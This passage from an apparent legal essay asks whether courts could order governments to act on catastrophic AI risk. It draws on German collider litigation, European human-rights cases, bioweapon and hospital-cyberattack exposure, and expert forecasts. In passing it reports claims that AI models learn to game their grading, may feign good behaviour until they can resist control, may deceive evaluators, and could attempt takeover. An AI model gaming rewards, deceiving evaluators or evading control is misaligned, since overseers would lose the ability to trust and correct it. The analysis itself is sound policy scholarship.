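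Lack of government control might be less of an obstacle in a lawsuit over AI. The US government has no authority over an accelerator in Europe, but it can regulate AI companies in California. A plaintiff would still have to identify a law that requires the government to regulate them.

### Can a court forbid something that is merely dangerous?

Even a plaintiff with standing would be asking for an unusual order, because American courts, Johnson explains, rarely forbid conduct just because it is negligent. In an ordinary negligence case, somebody has already been injured and the court decides who should pay, but before the event the injury is uncertain. People who want safer roads or factories also usually turn to regulators and legislators, who can make rules for everyone.

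Johnson nevertheless thinks courts have the power, and relies on a 1946 case from Kentucky, *Harris Stanley Coal & Land Co. v. Chesapeake & Ohio Railway Co.* A railway wanted to stop a mining company from removing the coal pillars that held up a mountainside above its track. The trial judge refused because he thought the ground would probably slip, but was unlikely to do so while a train was passing. The appeal court accepted that a disaster was unlikely, but reversed his decision because a court "will not gamble with human life, at whatever odds".

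The facts of the case support a narrower rule than that sentence, which taken literally would prohibit most of modern life. The experts disagreed about the danger, but the judge had accepted the first step toward harm, that the mine would probably make the ground move, and the railway could identify exactly whose lives were at stake. The collider's opponents could not show even the first step, that the machine would produce a lasting black hole.

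Johnson also doubts that courts could weigh the scientific evidence in such a case, because anyone qualified to testify about particle physics either depends on the field for a career or fears being killed by a black hole. He proposes that judges who cannot assess the science should examine how the scientists reached their conclusion. They could look for defective theory, faulty work, credulity and bias. Johnson also names artificially intelligent machines among the threats that might bring a real doomsday case to court.

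CERN was almost impossible to sue where it operated, because its treaties with France and Switzerland give it immunity from their courts. People with a complaint can only use the arbitration or similar procedure that CERN provides. The German claimant avoided CERN's immunity by complaining about her own government. AI companies have no such immunity.

### The German decision

The complainant was a German citizen living in Zurich, about 220 kilometres from CERN. She believed that, in the worst case, the planet had less than five years left. Because Germany was a member of CERN, she asked the administrative court in Cologne to order the government to use its influence there to limit the collider's energy to a level that older machines had already reached safely. She lost, appealed and lost again. She then filed a constitutional complaint under Article 2(2) of Germany's Basic Law, which protects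 life and physical integrity.

The Federal Constitutional Court declined to accept the complaint on 18 February 2010, holding that the complainant had not substantiated it well enough to make it admissible (BVerfG 2010). The court's reasoning is much more favourable to a future claimant than the result.

The claimant had asked only for an urgent order and had not been through a full trial, but the judges did not reject her complaint for that reason. CERN was already restarting the collider, and they did not expect a final judgment before it reached the energy she feared. If she was right, she would have permanently lost her rights by waiting. The judges' reasoning here concerned only which proceedings she had to complete first, but an AI claimant could use it against a government that tells them to come back after years of litigation.

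All public authorities must protect life, including from other people's unlawful conduct, but they do not have to eliminate every imaginable risk. The court will find a breach only if the authorities have done nothing, or if their measures are wholly unsuitable or fall far short of the protection required. When they make decisions with uncertain consequences in an unexplored field, they have a heightened responsibility and must gather as much information as they can.

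The greater the potential harm to life or health, the lower the probability at which the state must act. If many people could suffer serious harm, the state must in principle act once someone has recognised early signs that the danger is developing. If a scientific project could have consequences of "apocalyptic" extent, they must be practically ruled out according to the current state of science and technology.

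The judges gave no formula, and an attempt to supply one shows why they needed a further condition. Suppose that a state must act whenever

probability of the event × number of deaths ≥ 0.01

An accident that would kill 100 people would then require action at a probability of 1 in 10,000, and an event that would kill 8 billion people would require it at 1 in 800 billion. Nobody can measure a probability that small, or prove that an invented catastrophe falls below it, so anyone could block any project by describing a terrible enough outcome.

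The claimant must first show that a danger exists. The danger does not have to be certain, and most experts do not have to believe in it. If experts are discussing a plausible way a catastrophe could occur, or at least cannot completely exclude one, the state must take suitable precautions. If the state is itself involved in the activity, it must refrain from taking part. But the claimant cannot just point to isolated warnings or demand that the government disprove them, because the authorities would then be unable to distinguish the warnings they must investigate from "irrelevant hypothetical prophecies".

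Risks beyond reasonable doubt of this kind are only residual risks, which exist because human knowledge is limited. A society that depends on science and technology cannot escape them, and the judges said that all citizens must bear them.

Courts check whether the government has assessed the risk properly, but do not replace its view of a scientific controversy with their own. The government must consider all tenable scientific findings but need not follow every opinion. In this case, it had concluded that the collider was safe. Most scientists who had studied the question ruled out even the assumptions behind the disaster scenarios, and the minority claimed only that nobody had refuted them.

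### Why she lost

The news report *German fails to prove atom-smasher will end world* (2010) quoted the court's remark about overwhelming scientific opinion and its finding that the complainant could not explain coherently how her fears would come about. That finding decided her complaint. The scientific consensus mattered mainly because it made the government's assessment reasonable.

The BVerfG found that her explanation relied partly on a general distrust of the laws of physics and did not engage properly with the evidence against her. Some of the ideas she added, such as an "atto-quasar", had not appeared in any scientific publication, and by her own account nobody had worked them out even in outline. The court also found her reasoning circular, since she argued that the experiment was dangerous because it could cause the disasters she predicted. It held that she still had to show at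 least a conceivable connection between the experiment and those disasters, however large they would be.

The judges contrasted her case with two earlier ones about nuclear power. In those cases, everyone agreed that a reactor holds deadly radioactive material, and the dispute was about whether engineers could contain it. In the collider case, the existence of the danger was itself in dispute. In a later ruling, after the collider had started running, another German court relied on CERN's 2003 and 2008 safety reports. Live Science's *Atom Smasher Won't Create Planet-Eating Black Hole, Court Says* quotes a statement on that ruling, according to which a hazard was "impossible" given the state of science.

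The BVerfG did not rely on the fact that everyone shared the risk. It required the claimant to allege a direct and present violation of her own rights. The objection that she was in no more danger than anyone else would have fit naturally under that requirement, but the judges did not raise it. They also did not ask whether living 220 kilometres from the collider made her more exposed than someone in Australia. They came closest when they said that all citizens must bear residual risks, but that statement concerns which risks the state may tolerate, not who may complain about other risks.

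The number of people in danger lowered the probability she had to show. Under the Strasbourg test for climate change, by contrast, an individual has to stand out from the rest of the population. The German court later said expressly, in its *Neubauer* decision on climate change (2021), that a person can be individually affected even when very many others are too.

### What experts say about AI

Expert opinion is crucial under the German test. The people who built the collider and nearly everyone else who understood it said that it was safe, whereas some of the most serious warnings about AI come from people in the field.

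Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI systems on human feedback, told an audience in Toronto in November 2026 that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". His reasoning, as reported in Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'* (November 2026), was that developers reward their models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that the models are learning to game the grading.

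The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all signed the 2023 statement on extinction that Hunt cited. *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (Claims Journal, November 2026) reports that a complaint by non-profit groups in California cites company leaders' warnings that the technology could threaten humanity. Such statements make it hard for a government to dismiss the danger as a layperson's fantasy. They are less useful as evidence of how a catastrophe would happen, because a general warning describes no mechanism that a court could examine.

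METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, gave a more detailed assessment in its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026). Anthropic had claimed that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR's best guess was that this was correct, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that its own methods would detect a higher risk.

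Both sides could use the METR review in court. A government would quote its conclusion that the risk was low. A claimant would reply that a low risk has not been practically excluded, and that limited capabilities offer little lasting reassurance while companies are working to increase them.

Other experts are much less worried. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor treat catastrophic misalignment as the most speculative of the risks they discuss. They argue that organisations will not let an AI system make important decisions until it has proved reliable in less important ones, so dangerous behaviour should be discovered early. Experts also disagree about timing. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (November 2026), a debate published by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20 per cent chance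 that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median estimate of 2040 for full automation.

A sceptic could fairly add that nobody has seen an AI system take over, so the warnings are forecasts, even when they come from distinguished researchers. The scientists who vouched for the collider could point to billions of years of cosmic rays as evidence that it was safe. AI has no comparable natural experiment, so both sides lack the best kind of evidence.

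### Would an AI claim pass the German test?

An AI claimant could probably show more than isolated warnings. Experts disagree about the risk, and a substantial number of them think a catastrophe is possible. The sceptics mostly argue that it is unlikely, distant or preventable, and few could say that science excludes it, as the physicists did about the collider. If the BVerfG applied its 2010 reasoning as written, a scientifically discussed possibility of apocalyptic harm would be enough to require suitable precautions.

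The claimant would still need to explain coherently how training can produce a system with harmful aims, why tests might miss those aims, how the system could act on them, and why people might then be unable to stop it. Merely listing famous people who are worried would repeat the German claimant's mistake. The claimant would also have to answer Narayanan and Kapoor, because the judges expected a claimant to engage with attempts to refute the argument.

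One common argument about AI could fail for the same reason as hers. Some researchers fear that a dangerous system would behave well until it was powerful enough to resist control. If a claimant treats bad behaviour in tests as proof of the danger and good behaviour as mere concealment, no test result could count against the claim. The BVerfG refused to accept causal stories that nobody could check independently. The claimant would do better to rely on experiments whose results could have contradicted the claim, such as tests of whether models deceive their evaluators when given an opportunity.

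It is also unclear whether AI is more like the collider or the nuclear reactors. Everyone may accept that some AI abilities are hazardous and disagree only about whether companies can contain them, as an AI claimant would like to argue. There is no such agreement yet about a takeover, because sceptics dispute that systems will have both the ability and the tendency to attempt one. The claim would fall somewhere between the two cases, because the danger is much better documented than the collider's but much less certain than that of radioactivity.

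The decision has limits as a precedent. It came from a three-judge chamber, it interprets the German constitution, and its strictest sentence concerns scientific projects. The European Court of Human Rights has not adopted a rule that lowers the required probability as the harm increases.

### What the government could still decide

Passing the coherence test would not give the claimant a right to any particular AI policy. The court applies a strict standard to the danger but reviews the government's response leniently. The government would decide how to weigh Christiano against Narayanan and Kapoor, and it could choose among licensing, testing requirements, international negotiation and other measures. It could also consider the value of research, since the BVerfG warned against a duty to investigate so demanding that it stifles scientific freedom.

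If the government pointed to the European Union's AI Act, the claimant would have to show that the Act was wholly unsuitable or fell far short of what was needed, not merely that stricter rules would be wiser.

A claimant would do best to challenge the government's own assessment of the risk. Authorities must exhaust the available sources of knowledge and have experts evaluate the danger. A government would be vulnerable if it had never studied loss of control, had ignored serious research on it, or had contradicted itself, for example by calling the risk practically excluded after a speech like Dowden's to the United Nations.

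The parties could also dispute whose assurances a government may accept. Most of the physicists who wrote the collider's safety review worked at CERN, although outside scientists then examined and endorsed it. The BVerfG allowed the government to rely on established scientific knowledge. An AI company's risk report on its own models is not established scientific knowledge, particularly when an outside evaluator has called it inadequate. A court could require the government to obtain a better assessment without deciding how likely a catastrophe is.

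Even then, the government might have few ways to act on the result. Germany had a vote on CERN's council, but the judges did not decide whether its duty to protect life covers dangers created by an international organisation it belongs to. Germany has no vote in an AI company in California and could only restrict what the company sells in Germany.

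## People more exposed to an AI-enabled biological attack

A deliberately started outbreak would be much more likely to kill some people than others, unlike the black hole that the collider's opponents feared, which would have killed everyone. People at higher risk have an argument for being victims that an ordinary member of the public lacks, because their relative exposure is above 1 and they may be able to prove it with medical records and statistics from earlier epidemics.

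### Who dies in an epidemic

The risk of dying from Covid-19 rose steeply with age. Levin, Hanage and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the Age Specificity of Infection Fatality Rates for COVID-19*, estimated that before vaccines the disease killed about 0.01 per cent of people who caught it at age 25, 1.4 per cent at 65 and 15 per cent at 85.

People with weak immune systems were also at greater risk. *Factors Associated with COVID-19-Related Death Using OpenSAFELY* (Williamson, Walker and colleagues, 2020) analysed the health records of 17 million adults in England. After adjusting for age and other conditions, it found that people with an organ transplant died of Covid-19 at about 3.5 times the rate of others. Transplant patients take drugs that suppress the immune system and can make vaccines less effective.

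Care home residents are usually old and ill, and they share rooms and staff. They accounted for about 41 per cent of Covid-19 deaths across 22 countries, according to Comas-Herrera, Zalakaín and colleagues (2021) in *Mortality Associated with COVID-19 in Care Homes*.

Health workers are more likely than others to catch the disease, though they may be no more likely to die once they are ill. The World Health Organization (2015) estimated in *Health Worker Ebola Infections in Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone* that health workers were 21 to 32 times as likely as other adults to become infected during the West African Ebola epidemic.

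An engineered disease might not follow the pattern of Covid-19. In *1918 Influenza* (2006), Taubenberger and Morens note that nearly half of the deaths in the 1918 pandemic were among people aged 20 to 40. An 85-year-old who relied on the Covid-19 figures would be assuming that the attackers' pathogen behaved similarly. The transplant patient's argument depends less on which pathogen is used, because a suppressed immune system is a disadvantage against many infections. The same is true of the nurse's argument, because patients bring most contagious diseases to hospital.

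### An example with invented numbers

Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance of an engineered outbreak in the next ten years, and that 40 per cent of people would catch the disease. It would kill 2 per cent of the average people who caught it, but 10 per cent of those as vulnerable as the claimant. All these numbers are invented. The ten-year risk of death is then:

- average person: 0.05 × 0.40 × 0.02 = 0.0004, or 0.04 per cent
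- vulnerable claimant: 0.05 × 0.40 × 0.10 = 0.002, or 0.2 per cent

The claimant's relative exposure is 0.2 ÷ 0.04 = 5. Her absolute exposure is 0.2 per cent, or 1 in 500.

The chance of an outbreak appears in both calculations and cancels out, so she can prove that she is five times as exposed as the average person without knowing how likely an attack is. But if the chance of an outbreak were 0.05 per cent instead of 5 per cent, her own risk would fall to 1 in 50,000, and her relative exposure would still be 5.

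Relative exposure also depends on the chance of infection. A nurse with an 80 per cent chance of catching the disease and an average chance of dying from it would have a relative exposure of 2. If the vulnerable claimant could halve her chance of infection by staying at home, her relative exposure would fall from 5 to 2.5. A government would point this out, since the Swiss women's ability to protect themselves from heat counted against them under the climate test. The claimant could reply that nobody can stay at home indefinitely, and that a care home resident cannot avoid the staff.

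The deadlier a disease is, the less a vulnerable person's risk of dying can exceed the average person's. If a disease killed half of the people who caught it, a vulnerable person with the same chance of infection could be at most twice as likely to die as the average person. If it killed everyone who caught it, the two would be equally likely to die. A vulnerable claimant therefore stands out most in an outbreak that most people would survive, which is not the outcome that most worries AI safety campaigners.

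### What the Covid-19 cases required

The Court has already dealt with complaints that a state was protecting people badly from a disease. In *Le Mailloux v France* (2020), the epidemic was under way, so the applicant did not have to prove that one was likely. According to the University of Birmingham's *Le Mailloux v. France (ECtHR) and the importance parliamentary COVID-19 review*, he had intervened in a French case seeking protective equipment for health workers, patients and others. He then complained to the Court about restrictions on tests, preventive measures and certain treatments.

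The Court rejected Le Mailloux's application as an *actio popularis*. The European Court of Human Rights' *COVID-19 health crisis* (2024) explains that he had given no information about his own condition or how the alleged failures might have affected his health. The Court added that if the authorities denied him care, he could challenge the refusal in the French courts. That remedy would do little for someone who fears a sudden attack, because by the time a hospital turned her away, it would be too late to prevent the outbreak.

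*Zambrano v. France (dec.)* (2021) is weaker authority on victim status than it may appear, because the European Court of Human Rights did not consider it necessary to decide whether the applicant was a victim. Guillaume Zambrano, a university lecturer, objected to the French "health pass", which people needed to enter places such as restaurants and to use long-distance transport. He also complained that France's measures against Covid-19 were inadequate. The Court criticised him for complaining in the abstract, but it rejected the application because he had not first used the French courts properly and had abused the right to apply. His website generated standard application forms, and the Court received almost 18,000 of them as part of a campaign whose declared aim was to "paralyse" it.

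A campaign that wanted the Court to decide its case would not be abusive merely because thousands of people joined. Each applicant would still need to describe their own circumstances, and the Court noted that the standard forms in Zambrano's campaign contained no personal details. Adamowski found in *Pandemic-Related Cases before the European Court of Human Rights* that many applications failed because the applicants lacked victim status and relied on abstract concerns.

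Some applicants did describe their health. In *Fenech v Malta* (2022), a prisoner with one kidney complained that the authorities had not protected him from Covid-19. The Court examined the prison's response to the virus and found no violation, partly because he had not shown that he was among the most vulnerable. In *Riela v Italy* (2023), the applicant was a prisoner with severe sleep apnoea, obesity, diabetes and heart disease. He won his complaint about the quality of his medical care, but the Court dismissed his right-to-life complaint because he had too little evidence that the authorities had failed to protect him from the virus.

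Both men were in custody, where the state controls whom a person lives with and what care they receive. Outside prison, a care home resident is perhaps the closest comparison, especially if a public authority runs the home. A transplant patient living independently would have to identify another failure that affects her in particular, such as the lack of any plan for people whom vaccines protect poorly. A nurse in a public hospital could complain that the hospital lacked suitable protective equipment.

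These narrower complaints are more likely to succeed than a demand that the state regulate AI, but they concern readiness for an epidemic, whatever its cause, so the Court could rule for the claimant without mentioning AI.

### Attacks on people nobody could name

A claimant must show that the state has a duty to prevent the attack itself if that is what she wants it to do. The *Osman* duty covers identified people, and vulnerability alone does not make a transplant patient identified in that sense. An attacker can spread a disease without knowing that she exists. The later cases help such a claimant more because they concern duties to the public.

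In *Case of Mastromatteo v. Italy* (European Court of Human Rights, 2002), bank robbers fleeing on foot tried to take a passing car and shot its driver. The gunman was serving a sentence of more than 15 years for attempted murder and other crimes, and had failed to return from two days' prison leave. The Court accepted that Italy had to protect society in general against such prisoners, not just people it could identify as likely targets.

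Italy nevertheless won. The driver would not have died if the gunman had been in prison that day, but the Court held that the state was responsible only if the authorities also had reason to know of a real and immediate risk. The judge who granted the leave had relied on favourable reports from the prison, and Italian statistics showed that no more than 1.12 per cent of prisoners on leave absconded. By the same reasoning, proving that attackers could not have made a pathogen without an AI model would not by itself show that the state had breached its duty.

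*Tagayeva and Others v Russia* (2017) concerned the siege of a school in Beslan, which armed terrorists seized on 1 September 2004. They held more than 1,000 people, of whom over 330 died. The European Court of Human Rights found that the authorities had known at least several days earlier that terrorists were planning to attack an educational facility in the area on that date, but not which school. The Court held that the authorities could still have been expected to protect all the schools in the districts concerned, and that the risk to the "potential target population" was real and immediate.

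The European Court of Human Rights went further in *Case of Kotilainen and Others v. Finland* (2020), finding a violation even though the attack was not reasonably foreseeable. Police officers had seen a student's videos and wanted to take his gun. Their superior interviewed him for about 15 minutes, gave him a verbal warning and let him keep it. The next morning he killed ten people. The Court agreed with the Finnish courts that his posts had not revealed a real and immediate risk, so the *Osman* duty did not apply. But it held that Finland had breached a "special duty of diligence" that arises because firearms are so dangerous. It said the police should have taken the gun as a precaution once they had concrete reasons to doubt that he was fit to own one.

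The European Court of Human Rights applied the same reasoning to an illegal gun in *Case of Svrtan v. Croatia* (2024). A man fired an automatic rifle at someone else, and a stray bullet killed a 12-year-old boy who was cycling past. An anonymous neighbour had written to the police that the man had illegal weapons and had fired an automatic rifle in front of his house. Two other people had told the police that they had seen him carrying weapons while drunk. The police searched his house once and found nothing. Four days later another police department told them to make further enquiries, but there is no sign that they searched again before the shooting. The Court could not find that the police should have known of a real and immediate risk to the boy, but it held that they had not acted promptly and decisively enough on the reports.

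*Svrtan* is useful to an AI claimant because the state had never authorised the weapon and the boy was a chance victim. But in all these cases someone had already died when the complaint reached the Strasbourg court. The cases widen the range of people a state must protect, without giving each of them a right to complain before harm occurs.

### Is a general warning specific enough?

Public warnings that AI could help people make biological weapons usually name no attacker, place or date. Such warnings are probably not enough to trigger the duty to prevent a particular attack. In *Tagayeva* the Court contrasted the school siege with *Finogenov and Others v Russia* (2011), which concerned the Moscow theatre siege of 2002. Separatists had already taken hostages in a hospital in 1995 and in a maternity ward in 1996, so Russia must have known that a similar attack was possible. The Court still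 found the complaint that Russia had failed to prevent the theatre siege inadmissible, because there was no evidence that the authorities had specific information about it.

A claimant who relies on general warnings about AI has an even weaker case, because she cannot point to earlier attacks of the same kind. More specific information might come from an intelligence report about a group seeking a pathogen, or from an AI company that noticed a user repeatedly asking for dangerous help. The state would then have to act even if it could not tell who would be infected. But members of the public would rarely learn of this information in time to use it in court.

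The duty of diligence in *Kotilainen* is more promising because it does not require a foreseeable attack, though it does require "concrete suspicions" that someone is not meeting the conditions for possessing the dangerous object. Finland and Croatia already had adequate gun laws, but their police failed to apply them. If a state required AI companies to test their models for biological risks, and its regulator ignored evidence that a company had released a model without testing it, that failure would be quite similar to the Finnish police leaving the gun with the student in *Kotilainen*.

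If the state has no such requirement, the claimant must argue that it should have one. General warnings are more useful here, since the duty to regulate a dangerous activity depends on how dangerous it is, not on whether anyone has planned an attack. Governments could reasonably reply that withdrawing an AI model that millions of people use for ordinary purposes is a far more difficult decision than seizing the gun in *Kotilainen*, which the Court emphasised the police could have done easily and without significantly interfering with anyone's rights. The Court also said in *Tagayeva* that it does not supervise the political choices states make in fighting terrorism, and a government might describe its AI policy as one of those choices.

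### How much AI adds to the risk

In the claimant's example, the chance of an outbreak is 5 per cent, but her complaint concerns only the part of that risk that comes from AI. If the chance would have been 4 per cent without AI, AI has added 0.04 percentage points to her risk of death and 0.008 to the average person's. She is still five times as exposed as the average person, but most of her risk would exist without AI.

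The best public evidence on whether AI helps beginners in the laboratory comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a randomised trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026). Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on tasks that together modelled building a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers randomly gave 77 of them access to leading AI models and the internet, and the other 76 access to the internet only. The models ran without the safety classifiers that might have blocked some answers. Nobody taught the participants the techniques, and the staff who assessed their work did not know who had used AI.

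Four of the 77 participants with AI (5.2 per cent) completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent), so there was no significant difference. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

AI may still have helped people in the trial. The AI group reached more of the intermediate steps, and 68.8 per cent of them succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3 per cent of the other group, although this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues combined the results from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, where a value below 1 would mean that AI made success less likely.

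The trial was also too small to rule out a substantial effect. The researchers had planned for about 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the AI group to complete the core tasks. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. It did not test whether participants could obtain materials, set up a laboratory or carry out the whole process. It also did not test trained biologists, who are better able to notice when a model is wrong.

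The null result is losing value as evidence because the trial used models from mid-2025, though a government would cite it to show that AI adds little to the risk. Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026) treats the newer model as having reached the company's lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons, which covers non-novel weapons. In November 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold, which covers novel weapons. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), but doubted that such tests would catch a step change in advance.

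The lower threshold is the claimant's best evidence that the danger is more than conjecture, because it comes from the developer and concerns a particular model. A government that knew of the finding could not easily say it had no reason to investigate. But a threshold describes what a model can do, and the probability of an outbreak also depends on how many people want to cause one, whether they can get the materials, and whether the company's safeguards or the police stop them. Neither the trial nor Anthropic's findings measure these factors. Multiplying the chance of an attack by 1.4 would also be a mistake, because that estimate concerns success at a single laboratory task.

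Even if the claimant proved every number in the example, her risk of dying in such an outbreak during the ten years would be only 1 in 500. If the Court treated her death as the violation, it would not regard a violation as likely. She would have to argue instead that the state is already in breach because it is failing to reduce a serious risk to her. Her medical records would help to show why that failure affects her more than most people, but she would still need to persuade the Court that the risk is serious enough.

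## People whose lives depend on systems open to AI-enabled cyberattack

Some patients would die within days or weeks if a particular medical service stopped. People whose kidneys have failed usually need a machine to clean their blood three times a week. Others depend on a ventilator at home, a connected insulin pump, or a laboratory that matches blood for their transfusions. An attacker who disables the computers behind these services could kill such patients remotely.

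A patient who depends on a hospital open to AI-enabled cyberattack may have the strongest individual claim of anyone who might complain about catastrophic AI risk. Her doctors can name the hospital and estimate how long she would survive without it. Security auditors can document the weaknesses in its systems. Cyberattacks have disrupted hospitals before, and health officials have linked one to a death, so the harm she could suffer has a precedent.

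Some invented numbers show how far she stands out. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that, at some point in the next five years, an attack disrupts a region's hospitals for two weeks. A dialysis patient is certain to need treatment in those two weeks, while the average resident has a 1 in 1,000 chance of needing life-saving treatment. Suppose also that 2 per cent of the people who need treatment die because of the disruption. The five-year risk of death is then:

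- average resident: 0.10 × 0.001 × 0.02 = 0.000002, or 1 in 500,000
- dialysis patient: 0.10 × 1 × 0.02 = 0.002, or 1 in 500

Her relative exposure is 1,000, compared with 5 for the vulnerable claimant in the outbreak example. Her absolute exposure is no higher than that claimant's, so a government could still say that her death is unlikely. But she has better evidence of her exposure, because hospitals keep records of past attacks and nobody has comparable records of engineered pandemics.

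She can also do little to protect herself. She might ask to move to another hospital, but neighbouring hospitals often use the same suppliers. Having so few options would help her case if the Court applied something like its climate test.

### How a cyberattack can kill a patient

On 3 June 2024, a ransomware attack on Synnovis, a shared supplier whose laboratories test blood for the National Health Service (NHS), began months of disruption in London. In a ransomware attack, criminals encrypt a victim's files and demand payment to unlock them. NHS England's *Synnovis Ransomware Cyber-Attack* lists major hospitals, mental health services, district nurses and family doctors in six boroughs among those affected.

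The attackers could disrupt hospitals without touching their equipment, because the laboratories could not report results normally once the files were encrypted. Doctors need blood tests to decide, for example, whether a patient has a serious infection or can safely receive a drug. Without a result, they must wait, treat the patient anyway, or send the patient elsewhere. *Ransomware*, an analysis from the London defence think tank RUSI, names blood tests and transfusions among the most disrupted services. Two NHS trusts cancelled more than 10,000 appointments, according to The Independent's *Hospital patient's death linked to cyber attack on NHS*.

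One patient at King's College Hospital died unexpectedly during the attack. An investigation by the hospital's trust found that a long wait for a blood test result, caused by the attack, had contributed to the death. Claims Journal's *Cyberattack on UK Health Firm Contributed to Patient Death* (2025) describes this as the first known case in which health officials publicly confirmed that a cyberattack had caused or contributed to a death. pharmacy.biz's *UK health officials say patient's death partially down to cyberattack* (2025) notes that other factors also contributed, which the trust did not identify. The trust's finding therefore does not establish that the patient would have lived had the result arrived on time.

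In September 2020, ransomware disabled servers at University Hospital Düsseldorf in Germany, which stopped accepting emergency patients. An ambulance crew had to take a 78-year-old woman with an aortic aneurysm to Wuppertal, about 30 kilometres away. Her treatment started about an hour late, and she died. Prosecutors in Cologne considered charging the attackers with negligent homicide but could not establish that the attack had caused her death. After an autopsy and consultations with doctors, they concluded that she was so ill that she would have died whichever hospital had admitted her.

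King's College Hospital was asking what had contributed to a death, whereas the prosecutors had to decide whether they could prove that a crime had caused one. This is hard to prove for emergency patients, who may die even with prompt treatment. A dialysis patient is often stable as long as her treatment continues, so it would be easier to show that an interruption had killed her. In a pre-harm claim, she would need medical evidence of what would happen to her if the treatment stopped, rather than proof of what had caused a death.

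Hospitals remain exposed to the same kind of disruption. *Cyberattack forces N.M.'s only Level 1 trauma center to divert ambulances* (EMS1, 2026) reports that the University of New Mexico's health system diverted ambulances and cancelled clinic appointments during a cybersecurity incident in October 2026. Its hospital is the only one in the state that offers the highest level of trauma care.

### When the state is responsible for a failing health system

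The European Court of Human Rights does not hold a state responsible under Article 2 for every avoidable death in a hospital. Its leading judgment is *Lopes de Sousa Fernandes v Portugal* (2017). The applicant's husband had an operation in 1997 to remove nasal polyps, developed bacterial meningitis and died a little over three months later. She blamed medical negligence. The Court found that Portugal had not responded adequately to her complaints about his death, but rejected her claim that the state had failed to protect his life.

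If doctors make a mistake, the state has normally done enough if it had adequate rules for hospitals and enforced them. The Court recognised two exceptional situations in which a state may be responsible for the death itself:

- Staff knowingly put a patient's life in danger by denying access to life-saving emergency treatment.
- A systemic or structural dysfunction in hospital services deprives a patient of such treatment, and the authorities knew or ought to have known of the risk but did not take the necessary measures.

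The dysfunction must go beyond a few cases of error, be linked to the patient's harm, and result from the state's failure to regulate properly. The applicant in *Lopes* alleged poor coordination between hospital departments, but the Court did not have enough evidence that the problem was systemic.

The facts of *Asiye Genç v Turkey* (2015) are closer to what happens in a cyberattack. A premature baby with breathing difficulties died in an ambulance after several hospitals had failed to admit him for lack of space or suitable equipment. A hospital whose computers are down may also be unable to treat a patient.

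Under *Lopes*, one nurse opening a malicious email or one hospital missing a software update would probably not make a state responsible. The claimant would have a better case if many hospitals were using software that its manufacturer no longer supported, inspectors had reported this, and the health ministry had neither set a deadline for replacing it nor provided money to do so.

Even then, the Court's conditions are hard to apply to a cyberattack. The Court also required that staff had denied emergency treatment while fully aware that the patient's life was at risk. In a cyberattack, criminals interrupt the treatment and staff usually do what they can. The claimant would have to argue that the relevant decision was the officials' earlier choice to leave a known weakness in place. The Court does not appear to have decided such a case.

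A government would also say that it has limited money and must choose between secure computers and more nurses. That defence is strong, because the Court said in *Lopes* that national authorities should decide how to allocate health funding. Article 2 also does not guarantee anyone an absolute level of security, according to the European Court of Human Rights' guide to the article. But many of the necessary measures cost little compared with a new hospital, and a government that already has security rules for hospitals cannot easily argue that enforcing them is an excessive burden. In the European Union, the NIS2 Directive requires larger healthcare providers to manage cyber risks, and *Kotilainen* suggests that a state can breach Article 2 by failing to apply such rules.

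The patients in *Lopes* and *Asiye Genç* had died. The guide also cites *Aftanache v Romania* (2020), in which medical staff refused to give a diabetic in a precarious condition his usual insulin. The Court applied Article 2 even though he survived. However, he had gone without treatment, while the dialysis patient is still receiving hers.

She might therefore have to meet the standard the Court set in *KlimaSeniorinnen* for applying Article 2 to climate change. It requires a "serious, genuine and sufficiently ascertainable threat" to the life of a specific applicant, and the threat must be close to the harm in substance and in time. Her medical records and an audit of her hospital would be strong evidence for most of this. The timing is harder to prove, because nobody knows when an attack will come.

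### What governments knew by the end of 2026

Official warnings from late 2026 help establish the timing. The most useful are from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), because it is part of the government of the United Kingdom, which is a party to the Convention.

On 3 November Richard Horne, chief executive of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warned of a possible unprecedented rise in cyber incidents in the coming months. He said attackers could now find and exploit weaknesses "tolerated for far too long" on a previously unimaginable scale (Martin, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, 2026). Experts had not yet observed a matching rise in exploitation. The NCSC also predicted AI-powered attacks on the country's critical infrastructure within two years and blamed "tech on the cheap" for leaving organisations exposed (NCSC,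 *Cyber chief*, 2026).

A claimant could use that announcement to show that the danger is close and that other hospitals share the weakness. It would not show how secure any particular hospital is, and a court that requires an imminent threat may still consider two years too far away.

By 24 November the NCSC was reporting "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers were using programs designed for authorised security testing, which use AI agents to do much of the work of an intrusion. These programs are faster and search more thoroughly than people working without them, and they cost little to run at scale, though for now they are easy to detect.

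ARTEX is the best known of these programs. JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026) reproduces an FBI alert that lists healthcare among the sectors attackers have targeted with ARTEX since at least August. The program lets people with minimal technical expertise attack many targets at once, and in some intrusions the attackers went from initial targeting to administrator-level access in less than three hours. A hospital that checks its security alerts once a day would be too slow to stop such an attack.

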